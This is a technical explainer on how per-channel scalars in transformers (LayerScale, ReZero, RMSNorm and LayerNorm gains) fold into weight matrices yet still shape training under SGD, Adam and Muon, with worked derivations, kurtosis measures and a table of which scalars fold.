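# Per-channel scalars that fold into weights but still shape training: LayerScale, ReZero and normalization gains under Adam

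## Residual streams, per-channel scalars and optimizers

Many neural networks multiply each coordinate of a hidden vector by a learned number, called a per-channel scalar. These scalars usually sit next to a weight matrix, so after training an engineer can multiply them into the matrix and delete them without changing the network's outputs. During training, however, the optimizer adjusts the scalars and the matrix as separate parameters, and it can arrive at different weights than it would have with the matrix alone. The scalars may therefore influence which coordinates the network comes to use. Understanding when this happens requires some background on transformers, the layers that contain these scalars, the common optimizers, and kurtosis, the statistic researchers use to detect special coordinates.

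### The residual stream and its rotation symmetry

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. A channel is one of these $d$ coordinates. An embedding matrix $W_E$ supplies the initial vector. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, then alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each of these blocks adds its output to the vector, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and all the block outputs so far.

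For a column vector $x_l$, the stream before block $l$, the usual arrangement is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + W_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream. In an attention layer it consists of the stacked query, key and value matrices, and in an MLP it is the first layer's weight matrix. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to the stream, and $\phi$ stands for everything nonlinear in between.

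Norm is a normalization layer, which keeps the size of the vector under control. The version in *Layer Normalization* (2016), known as LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the channels, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to each channel:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}} + \beta .$$

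The sign $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. RMSNorm, the subject of *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), leaves out the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The vector $\gamma$ is the normalization gain, and all its entries start at 1. Some authors use the name RMSNorm for the formula above, some for a version with one learned scale for all channels, and some for the division alone, with no learned parameters.

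With a single scale, the stream has no natural axes. Take any orthogonal matrix $Q$, that is, a rotation or reflection, and change the weights as follows:

$$W_E \to QW_E,\quad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top,\quad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}},\quad W_U \to W_UQ^\top .$$

The stream now starts as $Qx$ instead of $x$. Rotation preserves length, so $\mathrm{RMS}(Qx)=\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ and $\mathrm{Norm}(Qx)=Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$. The reading matrix undoes the rotation, since $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q = W_{\text{in}}$, so the block receives the same input as before. The block then adds its output, rotated by $Q$, to a stream that is also rotated by $Q$. The same holds for every later block, and the unembedding finally cancels $Q$. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress models by rotating the stream onto its principal components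 and cutting off the minor ones. Practical implementations add a small constant under the root to avoid division by zero, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives a short proof that the symmetry stays exact with this constant.

Rounding error could in principle break this rotation invariance on real hardware. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by applying random rotations to a trained model with single-scale RMSNorm. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, rose on average, but by far less than it varies between random seeds.

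A gain with unequal entries breaks the symmetry, because $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and $Q$ do not commute. With $\gamma=(2,1)$, the vector $(1,0)$ and a 45-degree rotation, and ignoring the normalization, applying the gain first gives $(1.41, 1.41)$, while rotating first gives $(1.41, 0.71)$. LayerNorm also depends on the coordinates because subtracting the mean singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Both obstacles disappear from the forward pass once the gain and the mean subtraction are folded into the weights instead of being applied separately. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the gain into the next reading matrix and the mean subtraction into the preceding writing matrices. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models in 4-bit arithmetic, also absorbs the gains before applying any rotation.

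### Two senses of "privileged basis"

A basis is privileged when something distinguishes it from its rotations. Elhage and colleagues (2021) defined this in terms of architecture, calling a basis privileged if some part of the model's design encourages features to line up with the coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction. The standard example is the activation function ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero. Its effect depends on the basis in which it is applied, so the hidden vector of an MLP has special axes. On this account, the residual stream has none. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds that special axes do not guarantee aligned features, because a network can still spread a feature over several neurons.

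Training can also single out a basis. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues found strong alignment with the channels in a stream whose forward pass treated all directions alike, and they tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer. A training procedure is rotation-equivariant if rotating the initial parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same result as training without the rotation. If the procedure has this property and the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred axes, such as independent Gaussians of equal variance, then every orientation of the trained network is equally likely, and features can match the channels only by chance. Without rotation equivariance, the stream can acquire special coordinates even if the forward pass treats all directions alike.

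In both senses, the set of axes is special, but no particular channel is special in advance. Reordering the channels along with their gains and weights changes neither the forward pass nor Adam's elementwise arithmetic. Which channels end up unusual therefore depends on the random initialization and the data.

### LayerScale and ReZero

Normalization gains act on what a block reads. Two other kinds of scalar act on what it writes. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, introduced LayerScale, a learned vector $\lambda_l$ on the output of each block $F_l$:

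$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_l)\,F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)).$$

All entries of $\lambda_l$ start at the same small value, which is 0.1 for networks up to 18 layers deep, $10^{-5}$ at 24 layers and $10^{-6}$ for deeper networks. This keeps the network close to the identity function at first. The vector form was also meant to group the updates of all weights that feed the same output channel.

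ReZero is older and simpler. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, gave each block one learned scalar, shared by all channels, and started it at exactly zero:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \alpha_l F_l(x_l), \qquad \alpha_l = 0 \text{ at the start.}$$

Their transformer version does without LayerNorm, which is why no Norm appears in the formula.

Touvron and colleagues state that LayerScale adds no expressive power, since its weights can be merged into the block's last matrix. The effective weight is then $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W_{\text{out}}$, in which row $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is multiplied by $\lambda_i$. For ReZero it is $\alpha W_{\text{out}}$. A shared scalar commutes with every rotation, but a diagonal matrix does so only when its entries are all equal. LayerScale vectors and RMSNorm gains start with equal entries, so a network that has them begins with a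 rotation-symmetric forward pass and loses that symmetry as training makes the entries differ.

### Four update rules

Let $G_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix $W$ at step $t$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and steps along it:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta M_t .$$

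Here $\mu$ is the momentum coefficient. The step is proportional to the recent gradient, so a weight whose gradient is ten times larger moves ten times as far.

Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)G_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t^2,$$

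$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

Every operation works entry by entry. The hats correct for the averages starting at zero, and the suggested settings are $\eta=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$. When a weight's gradient is consistent, the weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step whatever the gradient's scale, because a constant factor in the gradient cancels between numerator and denominator. The cancellation fails once gradients are as small as $\epsilon$. On the first step the update is $\eta\,g/(|g|+\epsilon)$, so a gradient of $10^{-4}$ gives almost the full step of $\eta$, a gradient of $10^{-8}$ gives half of it, and a gradient of $10^{-10}$ gives about a hundredth.

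Weight decay pulls weights toward zero. One way to get it is to add a squared penalty to the loss (L2 regularization), but under Adam the penalty's gradient then goes through the same division as the rest, and weights with large gradients shrink too little. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division. With $\rho$ for the decay coefficient, the resulting optimizer, AdamW, is

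$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \rho\,W_{t-1}\right).$$

Every weight loses the same fraction of its value at each step, regardless of its gradient. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) multiplies the decay by the learning rate, whereas Loshchilov and Hutter kept the decay coefficient separate from the base learning rate, so their decay coefficients are not comparable.

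Muon, from Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, treats the matrix as a whole. It takes the momentum matrix $M_t$ of SGD, writes it as a singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, and throws $S$ away:

$$M_t = USV^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,UV^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal entries of $S$, the singular values, give the strength of the update along each pair of columns. Muon sets all the singular values to 1, so weak directions in the gradient move the weights as much as strong ones. In practice it only approximates this. *NorMuon* (2025) describes a fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations, typically five, which use matrix multiplications to push the singular values toward 1.

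Adam's step depends on the choice of output axes, while SGD's and Muon's do not, as a small example worked out by hand shows. Suppose a weight matrix has two output channels and one input, with first gradient $(3,4)^\top$. Up to the factor $-\eta$, and with $\epsilon$ negligible, SGD steps by $(3,4)$, Adam by $(1,1)$ and Muon by $(0.6,0.8)$. If we rotate the output space so that the gradient becomes $(5,0)^\top$, the steps become $(5,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. When we rotate these back, the SGD and Muon steps are the same as before, but Adam's is $(0.6,0.8)$ instead of $(1,1)$, which differs in both direction and length.

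Muon's updates do not depend on the choice of axes, but this does not hold for the whole network. *NorMuon* reports that practitioners normally use Muon only for the two-dimensional matrices in hidden layers and leave scalars, biases, embeddings and unembeddings to an optimizer such as Adam. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), a study of normalization gains, reports that AdamW still trains the gains in its Muon runs. NorMuon itself adds a step that depends on the axes. According to *DGA-Muon* (2026), it divides each row of the orthogonalized update by a running estimate of that row's size, and in a matrix that writes to the residual stream, each row corresponds to one channel.

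### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

In trained transformers a few outlier channels often carry activations far larger than the rest. Kurtosis turns that observation into a number. Treat the $d$ entries of one activation vector as a sample with mean $\bar x$:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \mathrm{Kurt}(x) - 3 .$$

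The fourth power in kurtosis gives extreme entries a very large weight. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, or excess kurtosis 0, and Elhage and colleagues explain why it is the right reference. If the basis is arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction. In a wide space, the coordinates of a random direction look like Gaussian samples, and so do the coordinates of a sum of such vectors. The activations of their trained models had a kurtosis far above 3, averaged over many tokens. After a random rotation, the same activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

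Papers use the name "kurtosis" for different measures. Elhage and colleagues use plain kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian, while others subtract the 3. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) first computes the root mean square $s_j$ of each channel over all inputs and then takes $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4 \big/ \big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2$, without subtracting a mean. This measure is 1 when all channels are equally large and approaches $d$ when one channel dominates. The table gives all three measures for a four-channel vector whose first entry grows. The last column assumes that every input produces entries of these sizes.

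| Vector | Plain kurtosis | Excess kurtosis | Kurtosis of per-channel RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, −1, 1, −1) | 1.63 | −1.37 | 2.33 |
| (10, −1, 1, −1) | 2.24 | −0.76 | 3.77 |

All three measures rise as the first channel takes over. The excess kurtosis stays negative only because there are just four entries. The plain kurtosis of $d$ numbers cannot exceed $d-2+\frac{1}{d-1}$, which is 2.33 for $d=4$. Excess kurtosis can be much larger at realistic widths. For example, it is about 220 for a vector of 1,024 channels with one entry of 30 and the others at $\pm1$. Values of different measures also can't be compared directly. If every channel is an independent Gaussian of the same variance, the three measures give 3, 0 and 1, so a value of 3 means no sign of alignment in one paper and clearly unequal channels in another.

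Kurtosis well above the Gaussian value of 3 is good evidence that the channels are special, since a random basis would almost never produce it in a wide vector. It doesn't show whether the forward pass or the training made them so. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that the channels are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the features' own activations were Gaussian, a network could align each channel with exactly one feature and the kurtosis would still be 3. They think this is unlikely in practice because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning inactive on most inputs.

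## Which scalars can be folded into a weight matrix

To define folding exactly, compare a network that has scalars $s$ and weights $W$ with the plain network, which has the same layers but no scalars. The scalars are foldable if for every choice of $s$ and $W$ there are plain weights $W'$ such that

$$f_{\text{plain}}(x; W') = f(x; s, W) \quad \text{for all inputs } x.$$

The network with scalars can also compute any function the plain network can, because setting every scalar to 1 gives the plain network. When the scalars fold, the two networks can therefore compute exactly the same functions. The definition requires them to agree on all inputs, not just on the training data, but it does not determine whether an optimizer would ever reach $W'$.

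### LayerScale, ReZero and normalization gains

LayerScale multiplies the output of a block, and the block's last operation is the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, perhaps with a bias $b$. If $h$ is the vector that enters this matrix, then

$$\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,(W_{\text{out}}h + b) = \big(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W_{\text{out}}\big)h + \lambda \odot b .$$

Each factor $\lambda_i$ therefore multiplies the $i$-th bias entry as well as the $i$-th row of the matrix. Touvron and colleagues rely on this merger when they state that "adding these weights does not change the expressive power of the architecture".

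For ReZero, folding multiplies the whole output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and the whole bias by $\alpha$. In the ReZero transformer, the attention and MLP parts of a layer share one $\alpha$ (Bachlechner et al.), so it goes into two output matrices. At the starting value $\alpha=0$, the folded matrix is zero whatever $W_{\text{out}}$ was, so folding preserves the function but loses the original weights.

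A normalization gain comes before a matrix instead of after one. With $n$ for the normalized vector,

$$W_{\text{in}}(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = \big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)n + (W_{\text{in}}\beta + b),$$

so column $j$ of every matrix that reads this vector takes the factor $\gamma_j$. LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ needs a bias in the reading layer, and a network built without biases must gain one. *TPLA* (2025), a method for splitting attention across processors, applies the same identity to a compressed vector from which the layer rebuilds its keys and values. It moves the gain into the matrix that does the rebuilding.

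The difference between rows and columns is easy to see in a small matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \mathrm{diag}(10,1)\,W=\begin{pmatrix}10&20\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W\,\mathrm{diag}(10,1)=\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\30&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) gives each row and each column of a weight matrix its own learned scalar, making the effective weight $r_i W_{ij} c_j$, and merges the three factors before inference. It counts ordinary RMSNorm gains as column multipliers that standard transformers already have.

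### One scalar per layer or one per channel

ReZero's scalar and LayerScale's vector fold in the same way, but they relate differently to the coordinates. Let $F$ be the block's output for one token before scaling, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream after the block. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i g_i F_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda_i} = g_i F_i .$$

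Rotating the stream doesn't change the gradient for $\alpha$, which is an inner product, but it can change the gradient for $\lambda$, which depends on the axes. For example, if $g=(1,1)$ and $F=(1,-1)$, the gradient is 0 for $\alpha$ and $(1,-1)$ for $\lambda$. After a 45-degree rotation, $g=(1.41,0)$ and $F=(0,-1.41)$, so the gradient for $\alpha$ is still 0 but the gradient for $\lambda$ is $(0,0)$.

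ReZero's scalar therefore cannot single out a coordinate by itself. A ReZero network may still develop special channels, but something else must cause them, such as Adam's entry-by-entry treatment of $W_{\text{out}}$.

A scalar can also apply to a group of coordinates inside a block. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) gives each attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel) its own learned scalar. This scalar folds into the columns of the output matrix that multiply that head's output, and it scales the head's contribution to every channel of the residual stream by the same factor.

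### Hard cases

Whether other scalars fold depends on the operations around them. The table gives hand-derived results for a transformer with RMSNorm at the start of each block and at the end of the network. The derivations omit the small constant under RMSNorm's square root and assume that shared scalars are positive.

| Position of the scalar | One shared by all channels | One per channel |
|---|---|---|
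| On the block output | Folds | Folds |
| After the normalization at the start of a block | Folds | Folds |
| On the stream, just before that normalization | Cancels | Does not fold |
| On the skip path | Folds | Does not fold |
| After an extra normalization on the block output | Folds only if all blocks have the same one | Does not fold |
| Final gain, with tied embedding and unembedding | Folds | Does not fold |
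| After a normalization of queries and keys | Does not fold | Does not fold |

**A scale before a normalization.** A scale with unequal entries just before RMSNorm can't be folded into a weight matrix after it, because the scale changes the RMS by a different factor for each token. For example, suppose a scale of $(3,1)$ multiplies a two-channel stream. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ come out of RMSNorm as $(1.41,0)$ and $(0,1.41)$ with or without the scale, so a matrix that reproduced the scale after the normalization would have to be the identity. But the input $(1,1)$ comes out as $(1.34,0.45)$ with the scale and as $(1,1)$ without it, so no such matrix exists. If a weight matrix directly precedes the scale, the scale folds into that matrix's rows. Otherwise, an experiment that adds the scale changes which functions the network can compute as well as how it trains.

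**A scale on the skip path.** The skip path carries the stream past a block unchanged. Shleifer, Weston and Ott also tried ResScale, a learned vector on this path whose entries all start at 1:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda \odot x_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)).$$

The skip path has no matrix, but everything it carries came from the embedding and the earlier output matrices, so we could multiply those by $\lambda$ instead of scaling the path. This works for a shared scalar, because every normalization along the way removes it. With unequal entries, this block and all earlier ones would read a stream with unevenly scaled channels, and the example above shows that no reading matrix can correct for that. In a network without normalization, such as the ReZero transformer, we can undo the scaling by dividing each channel's weights in the reading matrices by its entry of $\lambda$, so ResScale folds there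 as long as no entry is zero.

Shleifer and colleagues found that ResScale lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.34 to 20.11 in a model with 125 million parameters and from 14.54 to 14.52 in one with 355 million. It did not help at 1.3 billion. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) compared LayerScale, ResScale and a combination of the two in image classifiers, and ResScale did best. Since ResScale does not fold, these gains could come from the additional functions the model can represent, from different training, or from both, whereas a gain from LayerScale can only come from training.

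**A gain after a normalization on the block output.** Some designs normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + \gamma \odot \mathrm{Norm}(F_l(x_l))$. The gain is then between the normalization and the addition. Without the gain, the block's contribution to a stream of $d$ channels always has length $\sqrt d$, so with two channels it lies on a circle. A gain of $(2,1)$ stretches the circle into an ellipse, which no choice of $W_{\text{out}}$ can do.

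Post-normalization, the arrangement in the original transformer, normalizes the sum of the stream and the block output, so its gain multiplies the stream itself. The next matrix that reads the stream could absorb this gain, but the skip path also carries the scaled stream onward, so the gain does not fold. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same accuracy for its mid-sized image classifier with post-normalization (84.15%) as with LayerScale (84.16%), which does fold.

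**A final gain with tied embeddings.** Many language models save memory by using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, with $W_U = W_E^\top$. Folding the final gain $\gamma$ into the unembedding would change it to $W_E^\top\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. If the matrices must stay tied, this also changes the input embeddings.

When the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, changing that matrix cannot always replace the final normalization's gain. In a network whose blocks all output zero, the score for repeating a token with embedding $e$ is $e \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(e)$ without a gain, which is never negative. A gain of $-1$ on the first channel makes this score negative for a token whose embedding lies along that channel. The gain folds exactly into a separate unembedding matrix, but adding one puts the network in a larger family. A positive scalar shared by all channels can be folded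 without untying the matrices. We multiply the embedding and all the blocks' output matrices by it, and the normalizations cancel it everywhere except in the final scores.

**Query and key gains under rotary encoding.** Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. A scale applied directly to the output of the query matrix, before the rotation, folds into the rows of that matrix. A scale applied after the rotation must first be moved before it, which works only if both coordinates in a pair have the same factor. For example, with factors $(2,1)$ and a quarter turn, the vector $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,2)$ if scaled first and $(0,1)$ if rotated first.

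van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *FPTQuant*, use the case that works. They multiply the keys by a scale, divide the queries by it, and prove that the attention scores stay the same when each rotated pair shares one factor. *QuantMLA* (2026) has a short proof from the same fact, that a multiple of the identity commutes with a planar rotation.

Several recent models apply RMSNorm with a gain to queries and keys before the rotation. The normalization comes between the query matrix and the gain, so the gain cannot be folded into that matrix, and the rotation prevents unequal query gains from being merged into the key gains. Even a single scalar shared by all coordinates cannot be folded into the matrices. Without gains, a normalized query and a normalized key of $d_h$ coordinates each have length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so their inner product cannot exceed $d_h$. Doubling the query gain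 raises this limit to $2d_h$, which no change to the matrices can do.

**Folding in low precision.** The identities above hold in exact arithmetic, but rounding can break them. LayerScale starts at $10^{-6}$ in the deepest networks. Multiplying it into a typical weight of 0.02 gives $2\times10^{-8}$, whereas the smallest positive number in the 16-bit format float16 is about $6\times10^{-8}$. The folded weight therefore rounds to zero, although float16 can store both factors separately. Quantization rounds weights and activations to a coarse grid, and van Breugel and colleagues point out that scaling before this rounding gives a different result from rounding alone. Their method uses this difference by choosing transformations that leave the function unchanged in exact arithmetic but make the rounding less harmful.

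A related problem arises in low-precision training when two learned factors enter a network only through their product, because one can grow while the other shrinks. Velikanov and colleagues note that this drift is harmless in exact arithmetic but makes training unstable in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. In their first runs with multipliers, it led to very large activations and eventually to divergence.

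### From foldability to "no privileged basis"

Foldability suggests a simple argument that per-channel scalars cannot give the residual stream special coordinates:

1. The scalar folds into a weight matrix.
2. The network with the scalar therefore computes the same set of functions as the plain network.
3. Nothing in that set prefers one basis of the stream to another, because we can rotate the plain network's weights without changing its outputs.
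4. The trained network therefore has no privileged basis.

For LayerScale and for the gain at the start of a block, every step of the argument except the last is sound. The rotation symmetry limits what an outsider can learn about a model, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses it to derive an impossibility result about recovering the model's weights.

The conclusion does not follow, however, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and training reaches only one of them. The symmetry guarantees that every network has rotated copies with the same outputs, but not that training is equally likely to reach each copy.

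Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, found a similar gap between what a network can compute and what it learns. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across its input. Yet they constructed a task with $d$ input coordinates on which fully connected networks need on the order of $d^2$ training examples under standard gradient methods, while for convolutional networks a fixed number is enough. Their proof uses the rotation equivariance of training, and they list what this requires:

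- **Update rule:** SGD with momentum qualifies, but Adam does not. Adam's training is equivariant only under reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.
- **Initialization:** independent Gaussian weights of equal variance qualify. Other independent distributions generally do not. Uniform weights, for example, fill a cube, and a rotated cube is a different shape.
- **Regularization:** a penalty on the sum of squares qualifies, but a penalty on the sum of absolute values does not. The vector $(1,0)$ has a sum of absolute values of 1, and after a 45-degree rotation the sum is 1.41.

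Li and colleagues consider rotations of the input data, so they need the Gaussian initialization only in the first layer. The same reasoning applies to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Suppose one training run has output matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, and a second run has the rotated matrix $QW$. The second run's gradient is $QG$, and an SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ takes it to $QW - \eta QG = Q(W-\eta G)$, the rotated version of the first run's new matrix. By induction, the second run remains a rotated copy of the first. With Adam, it stops being a rotated copy at the first step, as in the earlier two-channel example.

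With LayerScale, the induction fails even for SGD. The rotated copy must have the effective weight $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W$. We can factor this into a diagonal matrix and another matrix, but when the entries of $\lambda$ differ, those factors are generally not a rotation of the original $\lambda$ and $W$, so the two runs no longer correspond step by step. A normalization gain causes the same problem on the reading side, but ReZero's scalar does not, since $Q\alpha W = \alpha QW$.

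The timing of the folding also matters. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which describes a way for many parties to train a model together, folds the RMSNorm gains into the weights that follow them and notes that for training this is equivalent to removing the gains. Folding before training therefore gives the optimizer a network without those gains, while folding afterward doesn't undo any effect they had on the weights during training.

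Without rotation equivariance, the argument no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion could still hold for a particular network. Measurements are then needed to determine whether the channels are special.

### Reparameterization and the optimizer's metric

The last step of the argument also fails for a more general reason, which Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain in terms of metrics. A metric defines how long a step in parameter space is. The gradient gives the change in the loss for any small step, but choosing the steepest direction also requires a notion of length. With parameters $\theta$ and metric $G$, gradient descent in the limit of small steps follows

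$$\dot\theta = -G^{-1}\nabla_\theta L .$$

Ordinary gradient descent sets $G=I$, so the metric disappears from the formula. Now describe the same network by new parameters $\psi=\varphi(\theta)$, where $\varphi$ is invertible with Jacobian $J$. Automatic differentiation converts the gradient correctly, to $J^{-\top}\nabla_\theta L$, but the optimizer again uses the identity as its metric. Translated back into the old parameters, it follows

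$$\dot\theta = -(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L ,$$

which is gradient descent with a different metric. To keep the original path, the optimizer would have to use the transformed metric $J^{-\top}J^{-1}$ for $\psi$.

Suppose a single weight is $w = 0.1\,v$, with the scale fixed, and we train $v$ instead of $w$. If the gradient for $w$ is $g$, the gradient for $v$ is $0.1g$. A gradient descent step moves $v$ by $-0.1\eta g$ and so moves $w$ by $-0.01\eta g$, a hundredth of the step from training $w$ directly. Here $J = dv/dw = 10$, so the transformed metric is $J^{-2} = 0.01$. Dividing the gradient for $v$ by 0.01 gives a step of $-10\eta g$ in $v$, which moves $w$ by the original $-\eta g$.

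Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the same correction works for any metric, including Adam's, which comes from the second moment of the gradients. In practice, however, Adam recomputes its metric from the new gradients. In the example, these gradients are 10 times smaller, but the correct transformation would make the metric 100 times smaller, so Adam does not follow its original path either.

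The same paper shows that two parameterizations of one function can differ in more than their training paths. The researchers trained a network and computed its Laplace marginal likelihood, a model-comparison score that combines the loss with its curvature. They then rewrote the trained network with weight normalization, which splits a weight vector into a length and a direction. The loss term stayed at −143.4, but the total score fell from −212.7 to −227.1. They attribute the drop to the added parameters and to a curvature term that depends on the parameterization.

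The invariance result is exact only for infinitely small steps, and it assumes that the old and new parameters correspond one to one. A fixed nonzero scale satisfies the second condition, but a learned scale does not. If the network learns both $s$ and $v$ in $w=sv$, then $(s,v)=(1,1)$ and $(s,v)=(0.1,10)$ both give $w=1$, but the next step in $w$ depends on which pair the network has.

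## How SGD and Adam train a weight split into a scale and a matrix

For LayerScale, we can work out exactly how the next step depends on the split between scale and matrix. The effective weight is $V=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W$, with rows $V_i=\lambda_iW_i$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $V$, and $G_i$ its $i$-th row. The chain rule gives the gradients for the two learned factors:

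$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i}=\lambda_i G_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda_i}=W_i\cdot G_i .$$

Velikanov and colleagues give the same formulas in a form that also covers column multipliers and a single scalar for the whole matrix. The derivations and numerical examples below are worked out by hand unless a source is named.

### One step of SGD

SGD changes both factors at once. Multiplying the new factors gives the new effective row:

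$$(\lambda_i-\eta\,W_i\cdot G_i)(W_i-\eta\lambda_iG_i)=V_i-\eta\big[\lambda_i^2G_i+(W_i\cdot G_i)W_i\big]+\eta^2\lambda_i(W_i\cdot G_i)G_i .$$

The last term is negligible for a small learning rate. Without the scalar, SGD would change the row by $-\eta G_i$. The scalar multiplies that step by $\lambda_i^2$ and adds a second step along the row's current direction, which changes only the row's length.

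We can compare the two by splitting $G_i$ into a part parallel to $W_i$ and a part perpendicular to it. The step multiplies the parallel part by $\lambda_i^2+|W_i|^2$ and the perpendicular part by $\lambda_i^2$. If LayerScale starts at $\lambda_i=10^{-5}$ and the row has 1,024 entries of typical size 0.02, then $|W_i|^2$ is about 0.41 and $\lambda_i^2$ is $10^{-10}$, so the parallel factor is about four billion times the perpendicular one. At first, SGD effectively trains one number per channel and leaves the direction of each row at its random starting value.

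The same formula applies to columns for a normalization gain, and the imbalance is mild. The gain starts at $\gamma_j=1$, and if 4,096 hidden units take the channel as input with weights of size 0.02, the column's squared length is about 1.64, so the factors are 2.64 and 1. When several matrices multiply the same normalized vector, as the query, key and value matrices do, the gradient for $\gamma_j$ is the sum of their dot products, and changing $\gamma_j$ rescales column $j$ in all of them.

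### Why the scalars break rotation equivariance under SGD

LayerScale starts with equal entries, $\lambda_i=c$, so a rotated copy of the network is easy to construct: keep $\lambda$ and replace $W$ with $QW$. The copy's gradient is $QG$. Write $D$ for the diagonal matrix with entries $W_i\cdot G_i$, and $D'$ for the one with entries $(QW)_i\cdot(QG)_i$. Up to the factor $-\eta$, the first steps of the two runs are

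$$c^2G+DW\qquad\text{and}\qquad c^2QG+D'QW .$$

The first term of the copy's step is the rotated version of the original's. The second terms match only if $D'QW = QDW$, which does not hold in general. The entries of $D$ are the diagonal of $WG^\top$, those of $D'$ are the diagonal of $QWG^\top Q^\top$, and a rotation mixes diagonal entries with off-diagonal ones.

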